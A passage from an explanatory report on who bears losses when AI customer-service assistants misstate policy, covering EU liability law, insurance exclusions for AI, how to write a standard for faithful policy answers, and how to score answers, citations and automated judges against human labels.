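The European Union has gone further in making software suppliers liable, but for other kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, even if no one proves they were at fault. It counts software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product and treats its developers as manufacturers. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

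The directive doesn't cover a lost $120. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. According to the preamble, "pure economic loss", a financial loss that doesn't result from such harm, shouldn't trigger liability by itself. A product is also defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a wrong refund deadline poses little safety risk. The tour company can't use the directive to recover its $48,000 either, because only human beings have a right to compensation under it.

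The directive could matter more when an assistant acts on a rule than when it only states one. Suppose a photo-storage company's assistant misapplies the policy on inactive accounts and erases a family's pictures. If a court accepted that the software was defective, the family could claim the cost of recovering the pictures. The storage company might count as a manufacturer, since the definition includes a business that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker. The family could then claim the full amount from either the storage company or the maker of a defective component, and no contract between them could take that right away. But the directive states that information isn't a product, so if an assistant only gave a dangerous answer, its supplier would surely argue that the answer was information.

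The proposed AI Liability Directive came closer to the tour company's problem because it dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which can include financial losses. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in its 2025 work program that it would withdraw the proposal. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission published the formal notice on October 6, 2025. A European customer with a purely financial loss still depends on national contract, tort and consumer law.

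### Which insurance policies might pay

Many businesses have general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Misstating a refund deadline causes none of these, so the policy probably wouldn't have covered the error even before insurers began adding AI exclusions.

Those exclusions arrived in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers adopt. Its optional form CG 40 47 removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising from generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A narrower form, its *Exclusion* (2025), removes only cover for personal and advertising injury. Commercial insurers have since moved from "discussing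 to implementing" such exclusions, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. A deployer whose assistant defames someone, as Google's search summary did in the Munich case, could lose cover for that harm, but the forms change very little for refund errors.

Cyber insurance is also a poor fit. Fenwick, an American law firm, says cyber policies could cover, for example, data breaches involving AI systems, but nobody broke into the tour company's systems.

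Errors and omissions insurance is the most likely to pay, because it covers financial losses that a business causes through mistakes in its services. Fenwick notes that the version for technology companies could cover liability from software errors. That version is more likely to protect the company that sold the assistant than the one that deployed it. The tour company would need a policy that covers its own services and doesn't exclude AI.

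A deployer may not easily find an insurer to cover these errors. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions, that removes cover for almost any use of AI. It mentions promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer-service agent. A deployer with that clause in its insurance has no cover for the errors that an assistant answering questions about its rules is most likely to make.

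Even without an AI exclusion, the tour company could have trouble getting its insurer to cover the refunds. Liability policies usually pay only what the policyholder legally owes, and often forbid it to settle without the insurer's consent. If the company quickly refunds 400 people out of decency, the insurer may treat the refunds as voluntary payments and decline to cover them. Many errors and omissions policies also exclude the return of the policyholder's own fees, and an insurer could easily describe a $120 refund that way. The company should therefore call its insurer before it announces refunds.

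Insurers have also begun to sell policies specifically for AI. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the first notices of such cover were emerging by April 2026. A few products are older. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. If a supplier promises a certain accuracy and misses it, the insurance helps the supplier pay its customers. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian startup, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

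That kind of policy depends on a measured decline in accuracy, so a single wrong answer may not be enough for a claim. If the tour company's assistant answered 96% of questions correctly at the start and later fell to 84%, the company would have a good case. Its case would be much weaker if accuracy was still 96% and the refund deadline was among the 4% of questions the assistant got wrong.

### Following the $48,000

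The table shows how the loss might be split among the deployer, supplier and insurer. It assumes that any insurer that pays treats the 400 refunds as one claim and subtracts what the supplier has already paid.

| Supplier contract | Insurance | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Tour company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Refuses to pay | $0 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Standard terms | Pays above the deductible | $0 | $23,000 | $25,000 |
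| Negotiated accuracy warranty, 12-month cap | Refuses to pay | $18,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Negotiated accuracy warranty, 12-month cap | Pays above the deductible | $18,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The tour company bears $25,000 in both cases where the insurer pays, so all the benefit of the negotiated warranty goes to the insurer. Some policies divide recoveries differently, so a company paying extra for a warranty should check how its own policy divides them.

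Whether the refunds count as one claim matters even more. If the $25,000 deductible applied to each customer separately, the insurer would owe nothing, because each claim is only $120. Policies often combine claims that arise from the same error, so if one outdated help page caused all 400 wrong answers, the refunds would probably count as one claim. But if the model misread a correct page 400 separate times, the insurer could argue that there were 400 errors.

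### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The contracts put nearly all of this loss on the deployer. Whether that is sensible depends partly on who could have avoided the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the expected loss, but might not if someone else had to pay.

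If the 48-hour deadline came from last year's help page, the tour company, as the deployer, should bear the loss. Someone there could have corrected the page in ten minutes, while the model's supplier had no way of knowing which deadline was right. Making the supplier pay would give the company less reason to maintain its pages and wouldn't help the supplier prevent the next error.

The deployer also knows what is at stake. A supplier may earn a few cents from an answer whether it concerns a $6 postage fee or a $100,000 life insurance policy. If the supplier had to insure every answer, it would have to raise prices for everyone or forbid the riskier uses. The deployer can send the life insurance questions to a human. This is a good reason for some cap on the supplier's liability.

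The model may instead have ignored a correct page. Models in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank often failed even with the right documents. If 5,000 businesses each spent $2,000 on software to catch the same weakness, they would spend $10 million. A supplier that could fix it in training for $1 million would solve the problem at a tenth of the cost. Under the standard terms, however, the supplier's main financial reason to fix it is the risk of losing customers, who may not notice the weakness unless they test for it.

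The case for supplier liability seems strongest when the supplier changes a model that the deployer has already tested. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI must notify a customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and the customer may then end the contract. But an update could easily make the model worse at following refund rules without OpenAI considering that a material reduction. The tour company can repeat its tests regularly, but only the supplier knows when an update is coming.

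In theory, the deployer and supplier could agree to assign each kind of error to whichever of them can prevent it more cheaply. But a small deployer that clicks "I agree" hasn't negotiated anything. A larger one could reasonably accept responsibility for its documents and its choice of tasks, and ask the supplier to give notice of model changes and pay for errors caused by unannounced ones. To enforce such a clause, the deployer would need records of the model version and retrieved passages used for each answer.

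## Writing down what counts as a faithful answer

A supplier can't guarantee that an assistant's answers are accurate until it and the deployer agree on which answers are right. A requirement that answers match the policy isn't enough, because two careful people can disagree about which answers match. The deployer needs a written standard that lists the rules, explains how they fit together, and states what a correct answer must contain.

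Suppose a shop has four rules about returns. It gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. For electronics, the limit is 14 days. Customers may return anything bought from November 1 to December 24 until January 31, and this date replaces both limits. For opened electronics, the shop gives only store credit. A customer who bought headphones on November 20 asks whether she can return them on January 10.

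She can return the headphones because the holiday rule gives her until January 31. January 10 is 51 days after the purchase, so both ordinary limits have passed. She will get a refund if the headphones are unopened and store credit if they aren't.

### Documents, owners and dates

The deployer first lists the documents in its policy corpus. The shop might list its terms of sale, its returns page and its holiday notice. An old blog post or a forum reply doesn't count, even if the assistant can find it. If Cursor had made such a list, it would have had to decide whether the one-machine rule was actually its policy.

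The list also needs an order of precedence for documents that disagree. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes searches in which the right document is one that overrides, under a formal order, the document most similar to the question. The order often follows dates but can also follow rank. For example, the shop could rank its terms of sale above its help pages and let the holiday notice override both for the purchases it covers.

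Each rule needs an owner who can decide what it means, and it needs the dates when it applies. Dates are easy to get wrong. Purchases stop qualifying for the holiday rule on December 24, but the rule has to stay in the corpus until at least January 31. If someone takes the notice down on December 26, the assistant may spend five weeks refusing valid returns. The shop should keep a copy even after January 31, because a customer may ask in February why it refused her return in January.

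*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that answers questions about Chinese administrative rules. The system stores each document's issuer, effective dates, region and the people it covers as separate fields, and uses them to exclude inapplicable documents before ranking the rest. Similarity alone can't identify which documents apply, because last year's rule and this year's may differ by a single number.

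On 200 questions about roughly 73,000 documents, the system scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for a Google file-search service without these filters. In one wrong answer, the Google service gave an allowance for new doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan, when the source set it at 200,000. The researchers were testing their own company's product, and the two systems also used different models and indexes, so the filters may explain only part of the gap.

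### One rule at a time

The deployer then breaks the documents into single rules, each with the exact words it comes from. The shop's record might look like this:

| Rule | Quoted text | Owner | Applies to | Effect on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, general limit | "Refunds within 30 days of purchase." | Returns manager | All goods | None |
| R2, electronics limit | "Electronics: 14 days." | Returns manager | Electronics | Replaces the 30-day limit |
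| R3, holiday rule | "Return anything bought from November 1 to December 24 until January 31. This replaces our 30-day and 14-day limits." | Promotions manager | Purchases between those dates | Replaces both time limits but not the store-credit rule |
| R4, store-credit rule | "Opened electronics earn store credit only." | Returns manager | Opened electronics | Changes what the customer receives, not the deadline |

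The last two columns matter because a rule can be ambiguous outside its document. "Electronics: 14 days" could also be a delivery time. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The supervisor shall approve all requests", which might be about vacation, overtime or purchasing.

A language model can draft these records, and a simple program can catch any quotations it invents. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract rules from the documents of Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, and a program to check that each quotation appeared there word for word. The model could write a separate list of rules for each case the bank treated differently, such as each account tier. The program checks only that the quoted words exist, so the owner still has to confirm that the record interprets them correctly.

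Some rules need to be split into many more parts than others. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts rules into facts to repeat, behavior to follow, simple conditions and complex conditions. A refund time of 5–7 business days is a fact, and "get the customer's explicit yes before changing a booking" is behavior. A ban on canceling a trip already flown is a simple condition. A baggage allowance that depends on three membership levels and three cabin classes is a complex condition. That one paragraph of policy contains nine combinations, and an assistant could get eight right but still charge a silver member for a bag that should be free.

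### Contradictions and gaps

Sami and colleagues define a contradiction as two rules that both apply to some situation but can't both be followed in it. The shop's two ordinary limits nearly meet this definition. If someone returns headphones on day 20, the general limit allows a refund and the electronics limit doesn't. Most readers resolve the conflict without noticing it, because they treat a rule about electronics as an exception to a rule about everything.

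If the holiday notice left out the sentence about replacing the other limits, the headphones would still count as "anything bought from November 1 to December 24", which would allow a return until January 31. But they are also electronics, and the electronics limit ran out on December 4. Preferring the narrower rule would no longer help, because the electronics limit covers fewer goods and the holiday rule covers fewer dates. The customer could return the headphones on January 10 under the holiday rule, but would be 37 days late under the electronics limit.

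*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a fixed order for resolving such conflicts in company AI systems. Software compares the priority assigned to each rule, then the rules' effects (a denial beats a permission), then how specific they are, and finally their versions. If the shop had given both rules the same priority, the software would apply the denial and decide against the customer. Favoring denials is a sensible default for deciding whether a program may open a confidential file, but a bad one for consumer rights. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, a consumer term with two possible meanings is read in the consumer's favor.

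The shop should put the missing sentence back. Until it does, the standard shouldn't list either answer as correct. The assistant should hand the question to a human and tell the customer not to post anything yet.

Finding these conflicts by hand is slow, since 1,755 clauses make more than 1.5 million pairs. Sami and colleagues use software to select pairs that might conflict, and a language model then reads each pair with its surrounding text. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies, and the best model found 76 of them with 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding text, the same model found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The models were much worse at spotting contradictions between two documents than within one, and those are probably the ones human reviewers miss too.

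The software also found five real contradictions in published policies. One University of South Florida regulation bars employees without permanent status from filing a grievance over a termination, while another lets them file one over the wrongful application of a regulation. An assistant could quote either regulation accurately and still mislead someone who had just lost a job.

Documents that don't contradict each other can still leave questions open. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, suggests checking whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on anything unstated. The shop's holiday rule leaves edge cases unsettled, such as whether a parcel must arrive by January 31 or only be in the mail by then, and whether someone who received the headphones as a gift can return them.

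Cao applied these tests to the rules of a simulated airline and found that 7 of 50 test tasks had more than one defensible answer. The rules let passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin and let passengers with other tickets change flights, but they leave unclear whether someone may upgrade just to be able to change flights. The test's maintainers later dealt with such tasks one by one, and gave opposite answers to two that depended on this question. Cao recommends adding one clarifying sentence to the policy instead. A shop that corrects its assistant one reply at a time can expect similar inconsistencies.

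### What the answer must contain

An assistant has to go a little beyond the text, because none of the shop's rules mentions headphones or January 10. The standard should therefore state which inferences it allows. Otherwise, a strict grader could mark the correct answer about the headphones as unsupported. The assistant should be allowed to treat headphones as electronics, count days, and combine rules in the way the policy describes. It shouldn't be allowed to fill a gap with what other shops do, or combine two permissions to get around a ban.

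For each test question, the standard lists what the reply must include. Here that is the decision (yes), the last date (January 31), and the difference between opened and unopened headphones. The decision is easy to leave out. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines a test in which an AI agent had to tell managers what some equipment would cost and whether their budget covered it. The scoring program checked only the totals, so replies that got the budget decision backwards received full marks. Similarly, a check for only "January 31" would pass a reply stating that the holiday period ends on January 31 but the headphones are too late.

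A condition belongs in the answer if it could change the outcome and the customer hasn't already settled it. Xiao and Cai discuss guidance under which a worker may bring a family member to a grievance meeting if the employer's procedure permits it. If she asks who can come, the answer must include that condition, unless her question already does, as in "who can come if our HR policy allows them to?" Similarly, the assistant can leave out store credit when the customer has written that the headphones are still sealed.

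Graders should mark each required condition separately. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, lists six to eight critical actions for each scenario. The evaluation labeled 329 responses as covering every action, but it also marked at least one action as missed in 98 of them. A single question such as "Is this answer complete?" would be just as unreliable for grading answers about refund rules.

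The standard must also define when the assistant should do something other than answer. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on incomplete instructions, separates missing information from ambiguous information. A purchase date of "last fall" is ambiguous because the holiday rule covers November but not October.

| The customer's question | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Can I return headphones on January 10 that I bought on November 20? | Answer, and explain what happens if they are opened or unopened |
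| I bought headphones last fall. Can I still return them? | Ask for the date of purchase |
| Will you refund the difference if the price drops? | Decline to guess, and explain that the policy doesn't cover this |
| They stopped working after a week. What can I do? | Hand off, because these rules don't cover faulty goods and the law may give the customer other rights |

In the first case, the headphones are either open or unopened, and explaining both possibilities instead of asking saves the customer a message. The baggage question has nine possible combinations, so the assistant should ask which one applies.

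When the documents support only part of an answer, the assistant should give that part and say what it can't confirm. The system that Wang, Jin and colleagues built scored 92.3 on questions of this kind and the Google service scored 73.1, though there were only 13 such questions.

### Grading errors by their consequences

A critical error is a misstatement serious enough to cause a person loss or deny them a right. Wrongly telling the customer that it is too late to return her headphones is critical. Promising a cash refund for an opened pair is also critical, since she may pay to post them back and get store credit she doesn't want. Giving the deadline as January 30 is wrong but won't hurt someone who plans to come on January 10.

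The grade should depend on what happens when people act on the answer. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which evaluates AI in online medical consultations, grades an error mainly by whether a patient who acted on it would suffer clear and foreseeable harm, not by how medically wrong it is. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) offers a seven-point scale for harm from AI advice that fits policy assistants fairly well. A small financial loss scores 2, job loss or unstable housing 5, and foreclosure or bankruptcy 6. A deadline wrong by one day might score 2 at the shop and 5 at a housing office.

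If an assistant can take actions, those should be graded as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to score agents' errors from 0 to 10, with destructive operations and data loss at the top.

### Checking that the expected answers follow from the rules

The people who write the expected answers can also make mistakes or rely on knowledge that isn't in the documents. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) devised a policy-sufficiency check to find such cases in *AppSci-Bench*, a test of how well language models build AI agents for businesses. The check determines whether the expected answers follow from the written policy.

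A model lists the individual rules in the documents, each with a quotation that the researchers check against the source. A second model, the judge, receives those rules, the facts of a case and the expected decision. It reports whether the decision follows from the rules, contradicts them or concerns something they don't cover, and lists the rules the decision depends on. The researchers then remove the rules the judge listed and ask it again, for up to three rounds. As a control, they remove the same number of rules at random.

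For the headphones, the answer "yes, until January 31" should follow from the four rules. It should still follow without the 30-day limit, but not without the holiday rule. If the holiday notice doesn't say that it replaces the other limits, the judge should object to the answer even when given all four rules.

The researchers ran the check on three of their tasks:

| Task | Expected answers that follow from the policy |
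|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices against contracts and company policy | 59 of 60 (98%) |
| Turning customer calls into structured records | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Reviewing contracts against company policy | 28 of 50 (56%) |

In the contract task, the policy defined violations more narrowly than the dataset that supplied the expected answers, so an agent that followed the policy perfectly would have lost marks. The check can also be wrong, because the judge sees the expected answer and may be swayed toward accepting it, and the model that lists the rules may get some wrong. A failure shows only that a person should look at the case. But the check takes little effort, and a deployer can run it before testing any assistant.

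### Judgment and everyday practice

Some rules deliberately leave the result open. The shop might let managers accept late returns "in exceptional circumstances", and a customer might write that she was in the hospital until February 3. Xiao and Cai accept a single expected answer only when the policy and the facts determine it, but here a manager could reasonably decide either way. The standard can still require the assistant to explain that a manager may make an exception, that nobody has agreed to one yet, and what the customer should send, and then to hand off the request. The shop could also decide that a hospital letter always counts, which would make the rule testable but take away some of the managers' discretion.

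Deciding what counts as a faithful answer is harder when staff don't follow the written policy. Suppose the policy allows returns for 30 days, but clerks have always accepted them up to day 35. If an assistant refuses a customer on day 33, it follows the policy but treats her worse than the clerks would have. She would get equal treatment if the assistant copied the clerks, but then nobody could check its answer against a document. Cao notes that human employees handle gaps in a policy by using their knowledge of the organization and their access to supervisors, and that language models have neither.

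The written text seems the better standard, because customers can read it, a tribunal can examine it, and New York's S5668 would measure a chatbot against it. But faithfulness to the text isn't worth much if the staff ignore it, so the deployer should treat each difference between the text and what staff do as a fault to fix. The shop can write the extra five days into its policy or tell its clerks to stop allowing them. A benefits agency may have only the second option, because its staff can't extend a deadline set by statute.

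Finding these differences means asking the staff, since some of the rules they apply may not be written down. In *AppSci-Bench*, the builder had to interview a simulated business user who gave details only when asked. Human builders uncovered 83% of the requirements, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, uncovered 65%. Only two people attempted each task, but the result is a good reason not to leave these interviews entirely to an AI.

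### How many errors to accept

No assistant will be right every time, so the standard needs a tolerance. A simple formula gives a starting point:

expected cost = answers × critical-error rate × share of people who rely on the error × average loss

If the shop's assistant gives 100,000 answers a year and 0.7% contain a critical error, it gives 700 bad answers. If 10% of the people who receive them rely on them and lose an average of $50 each, then 70 people lose a total of $3,500. To keep the total below $1,000, the shop would need an error rate under 0.2%. That would save $2,500 a year, which on these figures alone wouldn't justify spending $20,000.

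The formula includes all losses, no matter who bears them. A shop that counts only what it ends up paying will get a lower figure, because many people won't complain about $50. The share of people who rely on an error is usually a guess, and doubling it doubles the estimated cost.

An average can also hide a rare large loss. If one of those 70 people loses $20,000, the total rises from $3,500 to $23,450. A small sample of complaints could easily miss that person, so a deployer should calculate the cost separately for subjects where a single error could be ruinous, or send those questions to a human.

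The figures may not include errors that deny people their rights. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that it is too late to return her headphones, she will probably keep them and never contact the shop again, and the shop will simply record one refund fewer. For rights such as medical leave or a disability benefit, the cash value also leaves out much of what the person has lost. A deployer should set a separate, much lower limit for these errors, whatever the formula gives.

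The formula also treats errors as unrelated when they may all have the same cause. If the assistant can't find the holiday rule, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about a late return in January. With 5,000 such customers and the same assumptions about reliance and loss, that one fault costs $25,000, about seven times the estimate for the whole year. A test in September could easily miss the fault if the questions came from that month's customers, few of whom ask about holiday returns. The shop therefore needs a tolerance for each important rule as well as for the assistant as a whole, and it should test the holiday rule before November 1.

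## Measuring whether answers and citations are supported

A shop that accepts critical errors in 0.2% of its assistant's answers needs a way to count them. Staff can compare a few dozen conversations with the rules, but not 100,000 a year, so software has to check most of them.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The customer with the headphones has until January 31 to return them under the holiday rule (R3), but gets only store credit if she has opened them (R4). Suppose the assistant replies, "Yes, you can return them [R3]. You will get a full refund [R1]. You have until January 31 [R3]. Return postage is free."

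The scorer splits the reply into claims, here one per sentence, and checks each against the rules. It also needs the customer's question, because R3 supports the first claim only for someone who bought during the holiday period.

| Claim | Rule cited | Do the rules support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can return them | R3 | Yes |
| You will get a full refund | R1 | No, because this is true only if they are unopened |
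| You have until January 31 | R3 | Yes |
| Return postage is free | None | No, because the rules don't mention postage |

The rules support two of the four claims, so the reply's faithfulness is 2/4, or 50%.

This method draws heavily on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. *FActScore* split the text into "atomic facts" because whole sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost about $4 per biography.

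*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to retrieval-augmented generation and uses a language model for both steps. The model lists the statements in an answer, then checks whether each one follows from the retrieved passages.

The score depends on which documents the scorer sees. If the search missed R4, a scorer that sees only the retrieved passages might well accept the full refund and give the reply 3/4. The score would be higher because the search had failed. A deployer testing its assistant should therefore give the scorer every rule that applies to the question, including any the assistant didn't find.

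The score also depends on how much the assistant writes. Adding "Headphones are electronics" and "The holiday rule covers purchases from November 1" would raise it from 2/4 to 4/6 without correcting anything. Min and colleagues' formula gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the sources don't conflict. Neither assumption suits policy documents, where a wrong deadline can matter far more than a wrong opening hour and two of them may give different deadlines.

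### Scoring the citations

The standard definitions for citations come from ALCE, a two-score test that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages together fully support them. The first and third sentences of the reply pass. The second fails because R1 doesn't establish that she will get a refund, and the fourth fails because it has no citation. The reply's citation recall is therefore 2/4.

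Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations would still support it without that passage. Of the reply's three citations, only the two to R3 meet both conditions, so its citation precision is 2/3.

If the first sentence had cited both R3 and R4, the R4 citation would be irrelevant and precision would drop to 2/4. R4, the store-credit rule, doesn't establish that she can return the headphones, and R3 supports the sentence without it. But a sentence that gives both the January 31 deadline and the store-credit rule needs both passages, so both citations count.

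ALCE scores whole sentences, so punctuation can change the result. If the assistant had written "You can return them for a full refund until January 31 [R3]", citation recall would be 0/1. If the same sentence were split into claims, it would score 2/3.

Gao and colleagues automated the checks with an entailment model, a program trained to determine whether one text follows from another. It agreed with human labels on 85.1% of the recall judgments and 77.6% of the precision judgments. Agreement on precision was lower partly because the model couldn't detect when a passage supported only part of a sentence, while people gave citations credit for partial support.

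### The missing condition

Like faithfulness, the two citation scores can't detect an omission. If the assistant deletes the two faulty sentences and writes only, "Yes, you can return them [R3]. You have until January 31 [R3]," all three scores rise to 100%, although the reply still doesn't mention store credit.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, so a system that writes fewer facts may do better. The name "citation recall" is misleading here, because that score also covers only the sentences the assistant wrote.

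To catch the omission, the scorer needs the list of required points from the deployer's written standard. Both replies would score 2/3 against that list, because they leave out the difference between opened and unopened headphones. Gao and colleagues used a similar method for one of their question sets. They had a model draw three points from a reference answer, then checked how many the new answer contained.

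The deployer should report this score next to faithfulness, because it is easy to do well on either one alone. For example, an answer that pasted in all four rules would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't tell the customer whether she can return her headphones.

### High scores without the right documents

Programs that report a "faithfulness" score don't all measure the same thing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of searching for documents, using 250 biomedical questions. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for all five. When the model answered without any documents, the score rose to 0.978.

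The scoring program, DeepEval, looked for claims that contradicted the documents, and with no documents there was nothing to contradict. Under Es and colleagues' definition, the same answers should have scored close to zero, because nothing in an empty set of documents supports them. A separate score for relevance to the question did reveal the problem, falling from at least 0.658 to 0.287. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have favored its own work, but that bias isn't needed to explain the result.

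In the reply about the headphones, the promise of free postage doesn't contradict the shop's rules, and the promise of a full refund doesn't flatly contradict them either, since the headphones might be unopened. A program that checks for contradictions could therefore give the reply 4/4, while one that checks for support gives it 2/4. Bal and Puhan describe the measure as support in one place and as the absence of contradiction in another, so a deployer should test its own program with an invented fee instead of trusting the description.

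A score that measures support can be just as high when the assistant has used the wrong documents. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model that runs on a laptop write briefs with citations on 63 research questions. Each question came from a published paper, and that paper's references served as the correct sources. The model scored 0.580 for faithfulness when it was given those sources. It scored 0.581 when it had to use whatever its search returned, although it cited only about 40% of the correct papers, compared with 60% when it was given them.

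An assistant that accurately quotes last year's returns page can still score well on support, so the deployer also has to compare its answers with the expected ones.

Chaganti also found that simply showing the model the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved source, instead of the first 400, raised the faithfulness score from 0.45 to 0.58. A policy assistant might improve similarly if its search currently cuts off rules before their exceptions.

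### Scorers that work on some answers and fail on others

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (June 2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein tested whether an automatic scorer that works well on one set of answers can be trusted on another. They compared eight scorers with human judgments of 1,610 answer sentences from four datasets, and added a fifth dataset as an outside check.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. The table shows three of the eight scorers. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by meaning, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

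| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short factual claims | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| LFQA, long explanations | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
| ExpertQA, questions from specialists | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID, long answers with short quoted evidence | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but little better than guessing on LFQA. The length of the evidence may explain this, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words. Doubling the amount of text the model could read at once didn't help (0.527). Long answers aren't the whole explanation either, because the same model was the best of the eight on HAGRID.

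No scorer came close to the best on all four main datasets. MiniCheck was the most consistent, but every scorer was poor on ExpertQA. Ding and colleagues also tried picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth, as a sensible buyer might. On average, this scored 0.172 below the best scorer for the fourth dataset and did worse than always using the entailment model.

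Answers about refund rules are often short, like those in AttributedQA, but the evidence may be several pages of terms and exceptions. A deployer can't reliably predict from the audit which scorer will suit these answers, so it has to compare a few scorers' results with human judgments of its own assistant's answers.

### Checking an automated judge against people

Many deployers will want a language model as the judge, because it can follow written instructions about what counts as support. To validate one, the shop might collect 200 claims from real answers. Two people who know the policy label each claim separately, using the written standard, and then settle their disagreements. The judge labels the same claims without seeing theirs. The results might look like this:

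| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found it supported | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| People found it unsupported | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The judge agrees with the people on 176 claims, or 88%. That sounds good, but a judge that accepted everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

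People accept 80% of the claims and the judge accepts 84%, so they would agree on 70.4% of claims by chance (0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16). Kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The bottom row of the table matters more to a deployer than either figure, because it shows that the judge missed 16 of the 40 unsupported claims. That is a catch rate of 60%, but with so few unsupported claims, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%. The shop should separately count how many of the missed claims were critical errors, since a judge that catches invented postage fees may still miss wrong deadlines.

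The shop can use these results to correct later scores. The judge catches 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones. If it rejects 27% of next month's claims, the true share of unsupported claims is about (27% − 5%) ÷ (60% − 5%), or 40%.

Easy test cases make a judge seem more accurate than it is. Es and colleagues reported that their method matched human judgments 95% of the time, but it only had to pick the more faithful of two answers to each of 50 questions. ChatGPT had written one answer with the relevant Wikipedia text and the other without it. A judge checking a shop's assistant has a harder task, because it has to spot a single missing condition, such as "only if unopened", in an otherwise correct reply.

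A second AI judge isn't a good substitute for the human labels. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 of the answer sentences. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with people (about 0.47), so the shop would have been far too confident in the models' labels if it had relied on their agreement. The models matched the human label 93% and 88% of the time on AttributedQA, but only 58% and 63% on ExpertQA.

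As a scorer, Opus had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, so its performance did not collapse as the entailment model's did. But it cost roughly 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and failed to return a usable score for 15% of the items.

A judge model that passes validation may not stay reliable. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, had GPT-5.4 judge the same 300 answers twice on one day. It changed 12% of its verdicts, for a kappa of 0.76. Eleven weeks later they gave it the same answers and documents, and kappa with its earlier verdicts was only 0.14. For GPT-4.1, kappa was about zero, and the share of answers it accepted had risen by 41 percentage points.

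The researchers listed dated versions of both models, so fixing the version in the settings may not prevent this. The documents were synthetic aerospace requirements. The researchers had no human labels, so the results don't show whether the earlier or later verdicts were better. But a shop that compared September's score with December's could easily mistake a more lenient judge for a better assistant. It should rerun the judge on its 200 labeled claims before each comparison. If the catch rate has changed, the old correction no longer applies.

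### Citations attached after the fact

A citation can fully support a sentence even if the model didn't use the cited passage to write it. For example, a model might write "30 days" from its training data and then link to a page that gives the same limit. This doesn't harm the customer until the shop shortens the limit to 21 days and the assistant keeps answering 30.

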